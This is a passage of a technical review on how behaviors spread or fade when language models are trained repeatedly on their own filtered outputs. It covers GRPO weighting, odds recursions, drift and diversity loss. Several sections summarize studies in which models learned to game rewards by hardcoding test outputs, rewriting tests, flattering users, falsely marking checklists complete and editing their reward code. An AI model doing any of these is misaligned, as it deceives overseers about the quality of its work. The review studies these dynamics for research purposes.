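Under equal weighting, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts contributes 1/500 as much to training as one it solves half the time, because it supplies 1/500 as many successes. With GRPO's weights, it contributes about 1/16 as much. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyzes a stronger correction, in which the developer samples each problem until an attempt succeeds and trains on that success. This follows the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability p, which is equivalent to weighting each success by 1/p, or 1,000 for the rarely solved problem. Every solvable problem then supplies one example, as it would under a cap of one with unlimited attempts.

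GRPO usually gives a weight well below 32, because it estimates p from a small group. In groups of 16 the weight never exceeds 3.9, and at p = 0.001 more than 98% of such groups contain no success. The weight depends on how rare success is on the problem, not on how rare the behavior is. If a model solves a problem half the time by ordinary means, a successful attempt that uses a one-in-a-thousand behavior gets a weight of 1, like any other success.

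The extra weight may matter little for overall performance. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that RAFT, run as plain training on successes, was competitive with GRPO. The paper attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts on which every attempt failed, rather than to rescaling rewards. But the experiments measured performance on reasoning tasks, so they could have missed an effect on rare behaviors.

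### A fixed point above the starting success rate

Mroueh then asked what happens when GRPO repeats, with a penalty β on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. He assumed that each round finds the best possible model for its objective, and he left out clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the success probability pₙ after round n satisfies

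pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp[ 1 / (β·√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁))) ],

where p_ref is the reference model's success probability. The expression inside the exponential is the difference between the weights on a success and a failure, divided by β. Each round reweights the reference model from scratch, and the previous model matters only because its success rate sets the weights.

Under this recursion, the success rate usually approaches a fixed point, a value that the next round leaves unchanged, so gains do not multiply from round to round. Mroueh proved that every fixed point lies above p_ref. How far above depends on the penalty. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, the recursion settles near 68% with β = 1 and near 41% with β = 2.

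Mroueh found that the success rate failed to converge for p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5. In the first round, the large weight on rare successes raises the success rate to about 35%. Success is then no longer rare, so the weight shrinks. The second round starts again from the reference model with this smaller weight, so the rate falls to 0.15%. It then rises to 14% in the third round.

The recursion multiplies the probability of every successful attempt at a problem by the same factor, so the proportions among them never change. With a consistent filter, the behavior in the first filtering example could therefore never exceed 0.5% of attempts, the same limit as under exact copying. This limit may not hold in practice, because a filter may be partly random and learning on one problem changes the model's behavior on others.

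Mroueh tested the theory by training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with β = 0.1. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate barely improved on questions the model had never solved, as the theory predicts, and oscillated on some others. But at this β, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 500 million. If the formula had applied exactly, the model would have ended with a success rate close to 100% on nearly every question it could sometimes answer. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors. Because the gap is large, the recursion predicts the direction of change better than its size.

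### Copying without selection

A loop with no filter isolates the effect of copying. Its selection ratio w is 1, so under the odds recursion the behavior's frequency should change only through drift. With any anchoring, (1 − m)·w is below 1, so an implanted behavior should fade back toward its level in the original model.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reached a similar conclusion for linear regression. Retraining a model on its own unfiltered output leaves the estimate unchanged on average, while filtering the output moves the estimate closer each round to whatever the filter treats as correct. The filter's strictness affects how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends up, so an inaccurate filter can produce early gains that later stall or reverse. In a test on news summaries, they retrained a small language model for 15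 rounds. Quality rose and then leveled off when they kept the best eighth of the summaries, but only fluctuated around its initial level without filtering.

Copying can also lose information, as *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes for self-training in linear regression. Each transfer from teacher to student removes some noise, which helps, and some signal, which hurts more as the rounds continue. Strong patterns in the data survive best. By analogy, repeated copying might remove a faint tendency early, although regression has no direct counterpart to a rare behavior.

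In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) implanted a trait in a language model and then trained a series of models, each on text from its predecessor. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They tested seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss", general misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and misanthropy. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first model's.

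In two of the three settings, each cycle retrained the initial model. One setting used answers to personal dilemmas, and the other used free-form documents and only three of the traits. Most traits stayed level or faded. In the document setting, the trait was amplified in 12 of 270 trials. The loops had no filter that favored the trait, so they tested copying without selection. The results don't suggest that a behavior with a high selection ratio would fail to spread.

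The exceptions look like drift. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew when each cycle trained on 30 or 40 answers and the initial model had learned the trait from 24 examples. With 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also took one run in which the trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed. The trait grew in none of the repeats. For sycophancy, it grew in five of ten. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each cycle trained on 250 or 1,000 answers. If half of a model's answers show a trait, random sampling typically changes that share by about 9 percentage points in a round of 30 answers, but by less than 2 in a round of 1,000.

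Growth of the behavior often damaged the text. In one run that reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism, the answers became repeated emojis. A filter for correct work would reject most such answers, so this kind of growth would probably not continue in ordinary expert iteration.

The third setting used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues took the preferred response from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model. Traits grew reliably, and sometimes reached an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

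Training in this setting consistently pushed toward the trait, because the trait was one of the main differences between the two responses. This makes the setting more like selection than the others are. The difference between restarting and continuing is consistent with the calculation for partial fits, in which the same pressure can compound under continued training and stall under refitting. However, DPO also trains against the rejected responses, while expert iteration only imitates the successful ones, so the result may not carry over to expert iteration.

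### Four objectives on the same task

A loop with a real filter can still fail if the fitting step is poor. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to clean up files. An attempt passed if it deleted at least 5% of the disposable files, left the protected ones alone and kept the system usable. Each round, they retrained the base model on up to three recent collections of successful attempts and 500 fixed examples. The target was 1,000 training examples per collection, so the fixed examples made up about a seventh of a full training set. A behavior absent from the fixed examples would need a selection ratio above about 1.17 to grow under ordinary fine-tuning.

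Ng and Dodgson compared four training objectives from three starting datasets:

- Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word in the training examples equal weight.
- Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each word's weight by the probability that the model currently gives it.
- Fine-tuning with a KL penalty keeps equal weights and adds a pull toward the base, with a coefficient of 0.1.
- Anchored fine-tuning combines the probability weights with the same penalty.

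| Objective | Average success after round 6 | Outcome by round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | All three runs had stopped |
| Dynamic | 22.2% | One run had stopped; the others scored 64.0% and 17.5% |
| Ordinary with penalty | 3.0% | All three runs had stopped |
| Anchored | 61.5% | All three runs continued, averaging 92.3% |

The runs that stopped had too few successful attempts to train the next model. All six runs with equal weights ended this way between rounds 6 and 8. Ordinary fine-tuning does not necessarily fail in such loops, since earlier work with a similar procedure reported improvement using 4,500 training examples per collection instead of 1,000.

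Equal weighting gives full influence to useful but improbable behavior and also to improbable accidents in successful attempts. In the runs with equal weights, the base model assigned lower probability to the words in each new collection through the fourth round. Ng and Dodgson suggest that probability weights and the penalty together keep improbable words from changing the model's behavior too much.

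The same protection should make it harder for a rare behavior to spread. Dynamic fine-tuning reduces the push on a word's raw score from 1 − p to p(1 − p), which is a thousand times weaker at p = 0.001. It also follows the gradient of the average of p, which is highest when the model always makes the most common choice, whereas standard fine-tuning rewards matching the frequencies in the data.

Suppose a single word decides whether an attempt shows the behavior, and the filter has raised the behavior from 0.1% of attempts to 0.5% of the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to show the behavior in 0.5% of attempts. Dynamic fine-tuning would push that rate toward zero, and the anchored version, at its optimum, would leave it near 0.01%. A behavior could still spread on problems where it supplied most of the successful examples, because it would be the common choice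 there. Ng and Dodgson didn't track a rare behavior, so this prediction remains untested.

A weak model can still produce good training data for later rounds. When Ng and Dodgson refitted the base model on the round-6 training sets from the dynamic runs, using the anchored objective, average success rose from 22.2% to 66.8%. Refitting discards the previous model's weights, so a poor fit doesn't have to harm later rounds as long as the model still collects useful examples.

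A model can also change abruptly from one round to the next. One run switched from the dynamic to the anchored objective at round 6. Between rounds 7 and 8, the number of test items it passed rose from 80 to 187 out of 200, while the number of distinct final scripts it wrote fell from 190 to 22. Only one item kept the same script. By round 9 the model used just two scripts and passed every test. Ng and Dodgson counted scripts as different if their code differed at all, so the new scripts may have been reworded versions of an approach that was already common.

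Runs could succeed at a high rate while still writing many distinct scripts. Of the three runs that used the anchored objective throughout, one fell to 9 distinct scripts by round 8, but the other two still wrote 111 and 125 in round 10. Scripts that dominated one round could also disappear in the next. One dynamic run passed all 200 tests in round 5 with only five scripts, but after the next refit the model wrote 33 entirely different scripts and failed every test.

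## Observed cases of a behavior spreading

Researchers have watched behaviors spread through models' outputs in several experiments, and OpenAI has described a case from its own products. Most of these cases involved reinforcement learning rather than expert iteration. They are evidence that selection can spread a behavior, but they don't directly test the odds recursion because the two methods weight rare behaviors differently.

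### Competing answer formats

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (*Echo Chamber*, 2025) trained small language models from scratch, so they knew which data each model had learned from. Three of their datasets contain solved mathematics problems, each in its own format, so a text search can identify the format of a model's answer. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. The models were then trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most runs used PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that, like GRPO, changes the model in small steps and keeps drawing new attempts from the latest version.

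Under PPO, models consistently converged on one format. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass over the training questions, it was writing nearly all its answers in the TinyGSM format. In most runs, models converged on the format whose answers were most accurate at the start, as the odds recursion predicts.

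Two results don't fit a recursion with fixed acceptance rates. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data in the original training set, the model still began with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But PPO moved it to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and accuracy dropped. A larger, one-billion-parameter model moved to ordinary language, although that was its least common format at the start and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, ordinary language may have started with lower skill but higher learnability, and improved fast enough to overtake the code formats despite less practice.

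They also ran three rounds of expert iteration on some of the 150-million-parameter models. In each round they drew 64 attempts at every question, kept the correct ones, removed duplicates, and refitted the base model. After about as many training samples as in the PPO runs, a model that had learned all three formats still used a mixture of them, with a modest shift toward TinyGSM. Two rounds with billion-parameter models produced a similarly modest shift toward ordinary language. Accuracy was also lower than with PPO. One model that reached 60% with PPO was still below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

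Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the formats shifted more slowly than under PPO because every round restarted from the same base model, whereas PPO kept updating the latest one. This explanation works only if the model did not fully fit the data in each round. That is likely in practice, but two other features of the setup could also have kept the shift small.

PPO and expert iteration may have given different results partly because they ran for different numbers of rounds. PPO drew new attempts after at most 64 questions, so a single pass over GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions included more than a hundred updates. If TinyGSM answers were right 1.5 times as often as the others, three rounds of expert iteration would raise their share from 28% to only 57%, assuming the model reproduced the mix of correct answers exactly each time. Another possible reason is the removal of duplicates,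 which removes more samples from a format whose answers vary less. Zhao and colleagues describe TinyGSM code as simpler and more deterministic than the other formats, so it probably lost more samples. Repeating the three rounds with continued training would show how much of the difference comes from refitting.

One PPO model kept some of its ordinary-language answers when trained with a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the original model, though TinyGSM still became the most common format.

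### Rare hacks under reinforcement learning

All of these formats were common before training, but Deng and colleagues studied a rarer behavior in their SimHack experiments, which used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on programming problems with a planted flaw in the reward. In one version, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or just the examples. Before training, programs that passed only the examples were often faulty attempts at a real solution. Clear hardcoding, in which the program returns the expected outputs without computing them, was much rarer. Hardcoding still came to dominate during training runs of up to 400 steps.

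In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, by contrast, the first kind of empty answer to spread was always the one expected to collect the most rewarded samples at the start. By that rule, faulty attempts should have beaten hardcoding. They didn't, probably because hardcoding works on almost any problem with visible examples, while a faulty algorithm that happens to pass one problem's examples is useless on the next. Lyu and colleagues' empty answers could all be reused in the same way, so none had this advantage over the others.

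Deng and colleagues' simulator gives some support to this explanation. They built it to predict the onset of hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts hack. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the starting probabilities from many attempts by the untrained model, 1,024 per problem in the main experiments.
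2. Take the problems scheduled for the next training step and draw a random outcome for each attempt.
3. Score each outcome relative to the average reward for its problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use these scores to shift the probabilities on every problem, including problems outside the current batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planned end of training.

The shift in step 4 is based on A·Δ + b, where Δ is the change in a behavior's log-odds so far, measured against the "other" outcome, and A and b depend on the latest outcomes. The A·Δ term amplifies or suppresses an existing change, while b can start a change on a problem where the log-odds haven't moved yet. Deng and colleagues fit the strength of these effects to a few real training runs, then ranked the problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one increased hacking elsewhere. Sample programs from the top three problems all used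 shortcuts or hardcoding. One, for a grid-coloring puzzle, just listed the answers for three grid sizes.

The main accuracy test used a different flaw, which let the model write its own tests. The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans that differed in the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. For each plan, 100 simulated runs were compared with real ones. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of a plan to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

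Both average errors are slightly too low because one of the eight plans contributed an error of zero to each. This probably happened because none of that plan's runs reached the 50% threshold, so the last step counted as the onset. Without that plan, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator is still more accurate, partly because identical training plans can have very different onsets, and averaging 100 simulated runs removes more of that random variation than averaging five real ones. However, every plan drew on the same pool of problems, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method would work on new problems.

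The starting rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict the onset, because a model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach 50%. Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with hacks.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, controlled how many examples of hacking a model saw before reinforcement learning. Their task is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it returns both, so it can pass by rewriting the test. They collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini model and kept the 15,599 that passed. The model had cheated in about 1.2% of these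 (roughly 190). Since this filter accepted about 97% of attempts, it could have raised the share of cheating by a factor of at most 1.03, so nearly all the later growth must have come from other stages.

Next, they fine-tuned small models on the kept attempts and trained them with GRPO for roughly 600 steps. The reward depended on passing the test and using the right format. Cheating was close to zero when GRPO began, but it peaked at 80–90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable next word, and 85.0% of the time under random sampling. The second figure is the one comparable to a share of attempts.

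Neither of these models learned to cheat when Khalifa and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and went straight to GRPO. The researchers also removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same GRPO training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. This is good evidence that the small number of cheating examples caused the later spread. But the same examples had little effect on some other models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and cheating rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

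Khalifa and colleagues tested whether these models needed more exposure by fine-tuning three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at all three fractions, and it reached that rate sooner at the higher ones. At the lowest fraction, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both Qwen models reached between 45% and 52% at the two higher fractions.

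The fraction of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more often after training on 2,000 examples, of which 5% (100) showed cheating, than after training on a larger dataset with 190 cheating examples. Equal weighting of examples would explain this, since the fraction determines how often a model that matches its data will cheat when reinforcement learning begins. The larger dataset also contained about eight times as many honest solutions, which may have reduced the advantage of cheating.

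The growth of cheating in the main experiment was large by the standards of expert iteration. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began GRPO with a cheating share of 1.2%, as in its fine-tuning data, then the rise to 85% multiplied the odds of cheating by about 470. To match that in three rounds, expert iteration would need a selection ratio of nearly 8 in each round. Even if cheating always passed, ordinary attempts would have to pass less than 13% of the time. If they instead passed 78% of the time, as in the control run, the ratio would be at most 1.3. For three rounds to be enough, cheating would therefore have to spread before the model learned to solve the problems.

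The habit also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a programming test, the share of hacks among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training. The models mostly hardcoded answers there, instead of rewriting the test as they had in the arithmetic game. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. Another language model labeled the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

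### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

Expert iteration can also spread a tendency to hack rewards. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* reports an experiment with 15 rounds on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each round, the researchers took 100 prompts from each of four datasets, sampled five attempts at each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. The datasets rewarded undesirable behavior such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers then tested the model on four other datasets. One had the model choose between a good program that failed an incorrect test and a list of special cases that passed every test.

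Hacking became 2.6 times as common on the new datasets. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point, when the model could hide a complaint about itself from its user, to 19 points in the choice between programs. In its written reasoning, the model also mentioned more often how someone would evaluate the answer. This is the most direct sign among these cases that expert iteration can increase reward-seeking. But all the tasks were multiple-choice, so even random choices would often have counted as hacks. Hacking also didn't become the usual behavior on the new tasks. If the factor of 2.6 compares average rates, the average can't have ended above about 31%, because no dataset rose by more than 19 points.

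A behavior that the model almost never produces is harder to select. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tried to find such behaviors through in-context reflection. When an attempt scored too low, they showed the model its reward, asked it to think about how to improve, and let it try again in the same conversation, for up to five attempts in total. They added any successful attempt to the training data.

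Researchers trained GPT-4o mini on four tasks in turn, with one round of expert iteration for each. Each round started from the previous round's model. One task rewarded agreeing with a user's philosophical views, another rewarded overrating bad poems, and the other two were versions of a task that rewarded falsely reporting a checklist as complete. Only attempts that cheated earned enough reward to pass the filter. A fifth task, used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. The most serious behavior the researchers looked for was editing this code, known as reward tampering.

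Before training, the model never cheated on either checklist task or tampered with its reward in 10,240 ordinary attempts at each. A true rate of one in a thousand on any of these tasks would have produced about ten cases. With reflection, the model cheated in 2% of conversations on the second version of the checklist task but still never tampered with its reward.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then compared three training runs that used reflection with three that used ordinary sampling, giving both methods the same budget of generated text. After training, reward tampering appeared in two of the three reflection runs, where it was very rare, and in none of the ordinary sampling runs. Since the researchers never trained on tampering, these cases show that cheating on easier tasks can lead to more serious cheating elsewhere, but not that selection increases the share of tampering over rounds.

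The checklist tasks show selection more clearly. Two of the three runs with ordinary sampling stopped before training on these tasks because they found fewer than ten successful examples. The third run found 19 on the first version, from a budget of 1.5 million tokens (words or word fragments). After training on them, it found 342 on the second version from a budget of 100,000 tokens, or about 270 times as many successes per token. The versions differed only in how the checklist was presented, so most of the skill could carry over. This is only one run, and part of the increase may come from successful attempts becoming shorter. Still, the result fits the prediction that one round can be enough when no other kind of attempt passes.

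### A verbal habit across model versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a behavior that spread unintentionally. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was especially common in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that instructed the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explain part of the difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for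 the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

This measurement shows that the words were associated with higher reward, but not how much higher or whether the words caused the difference. A playful answer may mention a goblin and score well for other reasons, in which case the word would spread along with the traits that were rewarded. OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which rules out differences between tasks as the explanation, but not differences in playfulness.

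OpenAI also tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the instructions. The company inferred that the habit had transferred out of the Nerdy setting. The odds recursion would produce the same pattern if training multiplied the odds of a creature word by the same factor in both settings, even though these words would remain much less common without the instructions.

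The role of reused outputs is also an inference. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature words more common, some of the resulting outputs become fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning makes the words more common still. This is close to expert iteration spread over several model versions. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs, so we don't know how much the loop contributed.

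OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the behavior.

### Starting and final shares compared

| Case | Method | At the start | What training favored | Length | At the end |
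|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM format, Zhao and colleagues | PPO | 28% | Right answers | Under one pass over the questions | Nearly all answers |
| Same format, other models, Zhao and colleagues | Expert iteration, refitted | Mixed formats | Right answers | 3 rounds | Still mixed |
| Hardcoding, Deng and colleagues | GRPO | Rarer than other faulty programs | Passing all tests or just the examples | Up to 400 steps | Dominant |
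| Rewriting the test, Khalifa and colleagues | GRPO after fine-tuning | Near zero | Passing an editable test | About 600 steps | 85% in one model |
| Hacking on new tasks, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* | Expert iteration | Fairly common | Hacking on other tasks | 15 rounds | 2.6 times as common |
| Reward tampering, McKee-Reid and colleagues | Expert iteration | 0 of 10,240 | Cheating on other tasks | Up to 4 rounds | Very rare |
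| "Goblin", OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and reused outputs | No rate published | Playful style | Several model versions | Up 175% after one launch |

Each behavior that took over earned reward, and the model could already produce it, either from its original training or from added examples. Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly held steady or faded when no filter selected for them, so repetition alone doesn't explain the growth. The behavior that took over was often not the most common one at the start. Several behaviors also spread to settings where training had never rewarded them.

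None of these cases follows a behavior from about one attempt in a thousand to a majority over repeated rounds of expert iteration. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment comes closest in the size of its increase, but it used GRPO. McKee-Reid and colleagues used expert iteration, but changed the task after every round and never trained on the rarest behavior. The Alice and Bob experiment tracked selection between known policies, but the policies started out about equally common. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to notice and write about behaviors that spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues' results help correct for this, since two of their eight planted rewards produced no hacking.

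The missing measurement would be feasible. Estimating a share of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 25,000 attempts, of which about 25 would show the behavior. A training set with a few thousand problems and 8 attempts at each already provides enough attempts in every round. The researchers would need to choose the behavior in advance, label the rejected attempts as well as the kept ones, and remeasure both acceptance rates each round. They could then check whether the share grows as the odds recursion predicts.

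## Why outputs become less varied over rounds

Outputs can become less varied over rounds for three reasons. The first is selection. The filter removes failures, so approaches that fail more often than others are displaced by those that succeed more often. The other two can reduce variety even when no approach has an advantage. Each round keeps a finite number of samples, so some approaches that work equally well are lost by chance, which is called drift. Retraining can also favor approaches that are already common.

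In the idealized loop, only the filter reduces variety. Suppose a model fails on 60% of its attempts at a problem, solves it with algebra on 30%, and solves it with a diagram on 10%. A filter that accepts every correct answer leaves 75% algebra and 25% diagrams. The outputs are less varied because the failures are gone, but algebra is still three times as common as diagrams because selection preserves the ratio between equally accepted approaches. Once only equally successful approaches remain, the filter has nothing left to remove, just as the variance in reward eventually vanishes in Ferbach and colleagues' loop. Any further narrowing must come from drift or retraining.

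### Drift among equally good approaches

The Wright-Fisher model is population genetics' standard description of drift. Applied to expert iteration, it assumes that each round keeps n samples and that the next model uses each approach exactly as often as those samples do. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen attempts use different approaches. Two attempts by the new model each copy a kept sample at random. With probability 1/n they copy the same sample, and so use the same approach. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ with probability H. On average, therefore,

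H′ = (1 − 1/n)·H,

and after t rounds a fraction (1 − 1/n)^t of the original variety remains. After ten rounds, that is 6% for n = 4, 35% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 1,000.

If drift continues long enough, one approach replaces all the others, and each approach's chance of doing so equals its starting share. Diagrams would replace the other approaches in a quarter of runs. A behavior with no advantage that starts at 0.1% would do so in one run in a thousand and disappear in the rest.

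The value of n depends on how much the model generalizes. If it learned each problem separately, n would be the number of samples kept for that problem, which is at most 10 in ReST-EM and 1 in STaR. With n = 1, a single round would remove all variety on the problem. For a habit that carries over between problems, n is the size of the whole training set, often thousands of samples, so drift barely affects it. A model can therefore lose its alternative solutions to individual problems while its overall mix of methods hardly changes.

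The Wright-Fisher model also assumes that samples are independent. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a common software setting that violates this assumption. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one random seed for a batch gives every request the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in every round. Liu and Han trained small models on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia passages. Each round, they kept 2,100 of 4,200 texts and restarted training from the base model. In one model's outputs, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds, and by the end a single phrase appeared in every sample. With a separate seed for each request, the share stayed above 99%. With a shared seed that changed every round, it was still about 95%.

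This fast loss had a consistent direction, unlike drift, because the repeated draws favored the same words every round. They acted like a filter with a selection ratio above 1 for phrases that had no merit. The problem also affects published work. Liu and Han examined data from an earlier experiment that used such a setting with a 27-billion-parameter model. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

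### Favoring what is already common

When two policies are equally rewarded, policy-gradient training widens the lead of the more common one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't widen it if the model matches the frequencies in its data, but sampling that data at a low temperature can. When the choice between two approaches depends on a single word, sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between them to the power 1/T. At 0.7, the temperature Singh and colleagues used, a 3 to 1 ratio in favor of algebra would become 4.8 to 1 in the training data. If each new model learned the latest ratio and sampled at 0.7 again, the ratio would reach about 25 to 1 by the third round.

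Rare behaviors lose much more. Suppose a filter with w = 5 raises a behavior from 0.1% of attempts to 0.5% of the kept samples, and the new model learns that frequency exactly. At a temperature of 0.7, the new model would show the behavior in only 0.05% of its attempts, half the original share. The selection ratio would have to be about 8 to keep the share steady. The loss could be smaller for a behavior that depends on many words that are each fairly likely. But sampling at a low temperature may suppress a behavior that the filter favors.

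*ProofOptimizer* (2025), which describes training models to shorten formal proofs, offers some evidence that expert iteration preserves more variety than reinforcement learning does. Expert iteration gave better results than reinforcement learning when the best of 32 attempts counted, but worse results on a single attempt.

### What counts as a different answer

Whether variety has fallen depends on how one measures it.

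| Measure | What counts as variety | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Any difference in wording | One solution in many wordings |
| Unique word sequences | Phrases that do not repeat | Nonsense, which seldom repeats |
| Reasoning structure | Different intermediate calculations | Different plans with the same calculations |
| Distinct strategies | Different approaches, according to a judge | Differences the judge overlooks |
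| Entropy | An even spread over many variants | The loss of rare variants |

The entropy of a set of shares xᵢ is −Σ xᵢ·ln(xᵢ). A model that uses one strategy 91% of the time and nine others 1% each has an entropy of 0.50. A model that divides its attempts equally between two strategies has a higher entropy, 0.69, despite using eight fewer strategies. A behavior with a share of 0.1% adds only about 0.007 to the total, so entropy is almost useless for telling whether that behavior has survived.

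Counting unique phrases can be misleading too. One of Liu and Han's models produced incoherent text by the second round and strings of brackets and punctuation by the third, yet nearly all its four-word sequences were unique. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related "diversity illusion" in self-play training, where problems look different but require the same skills. The paper's remedy reduced the recycling of earlier material only from 59% to 53%.

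Selection can also increase variety before reducing it. In the earlier example with w = 5, the chance that exactly one of two attempts shows the behavior rises from 0.2% to 47% after four rounds, then falls to 11% after six.

### Variety over successive rounds

In an early experiment with language models, the variety of solutions rose and then plateaued. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran expert iteration on arithmetic word problems with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each round they sampled 96 attempts at every problem, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and trained the base model afresh on the rest. They measured how often solutions differed in their text and in their trace, the sequence of intermediate calculations.

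Both measures rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy also improved most. Trace diversity then leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept rising slowly. After four rounds, every solution from the larger model seemed to have unique text, but its trace diversity had peaked after two, so the variety added later was in wording rather than calculation. The models tested here solved at most about 6% of the test problems before training and had to learn to solve them at all, so the initial rise may not happen in stronger models.

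Havrilla and colleagues also tested the effect of fitting alone by training the smaller model on a fixed set of worked solutions. Going through the set four times instead of twice raised accuracy from 36% to 41%, but lowered the average number of distinct correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training problem from 3.7 to 2.9. This training had no filter and no repeated rounds, so only the additional fitting can explain the decline. A close fit to one worked solution per problem leaves little room for others, so the decline need not reflect a general preference for common approaches.

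In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve variety by training several copies of a model separately. Three copies proposed answers to competition mathematics problems, and three others criticized and revised them. A majority vote on the final answers replaced the usual check against a known solution. Each proposing copy then trained only on its own answers that agreed with the vote. Each critic trained on its own exchanges that ended in the agreed answer, including some where it corrected an early mistake.

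Between the first and fifth rounds, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% with Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% with Mistral. When a single model trained on the debates' answers, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell. Subramaniam and colleagues measured variety in four ways:

- how unlikely one copy found another's answers,
- how far apart the answers were as embeddings, which are numerical summaries of text,
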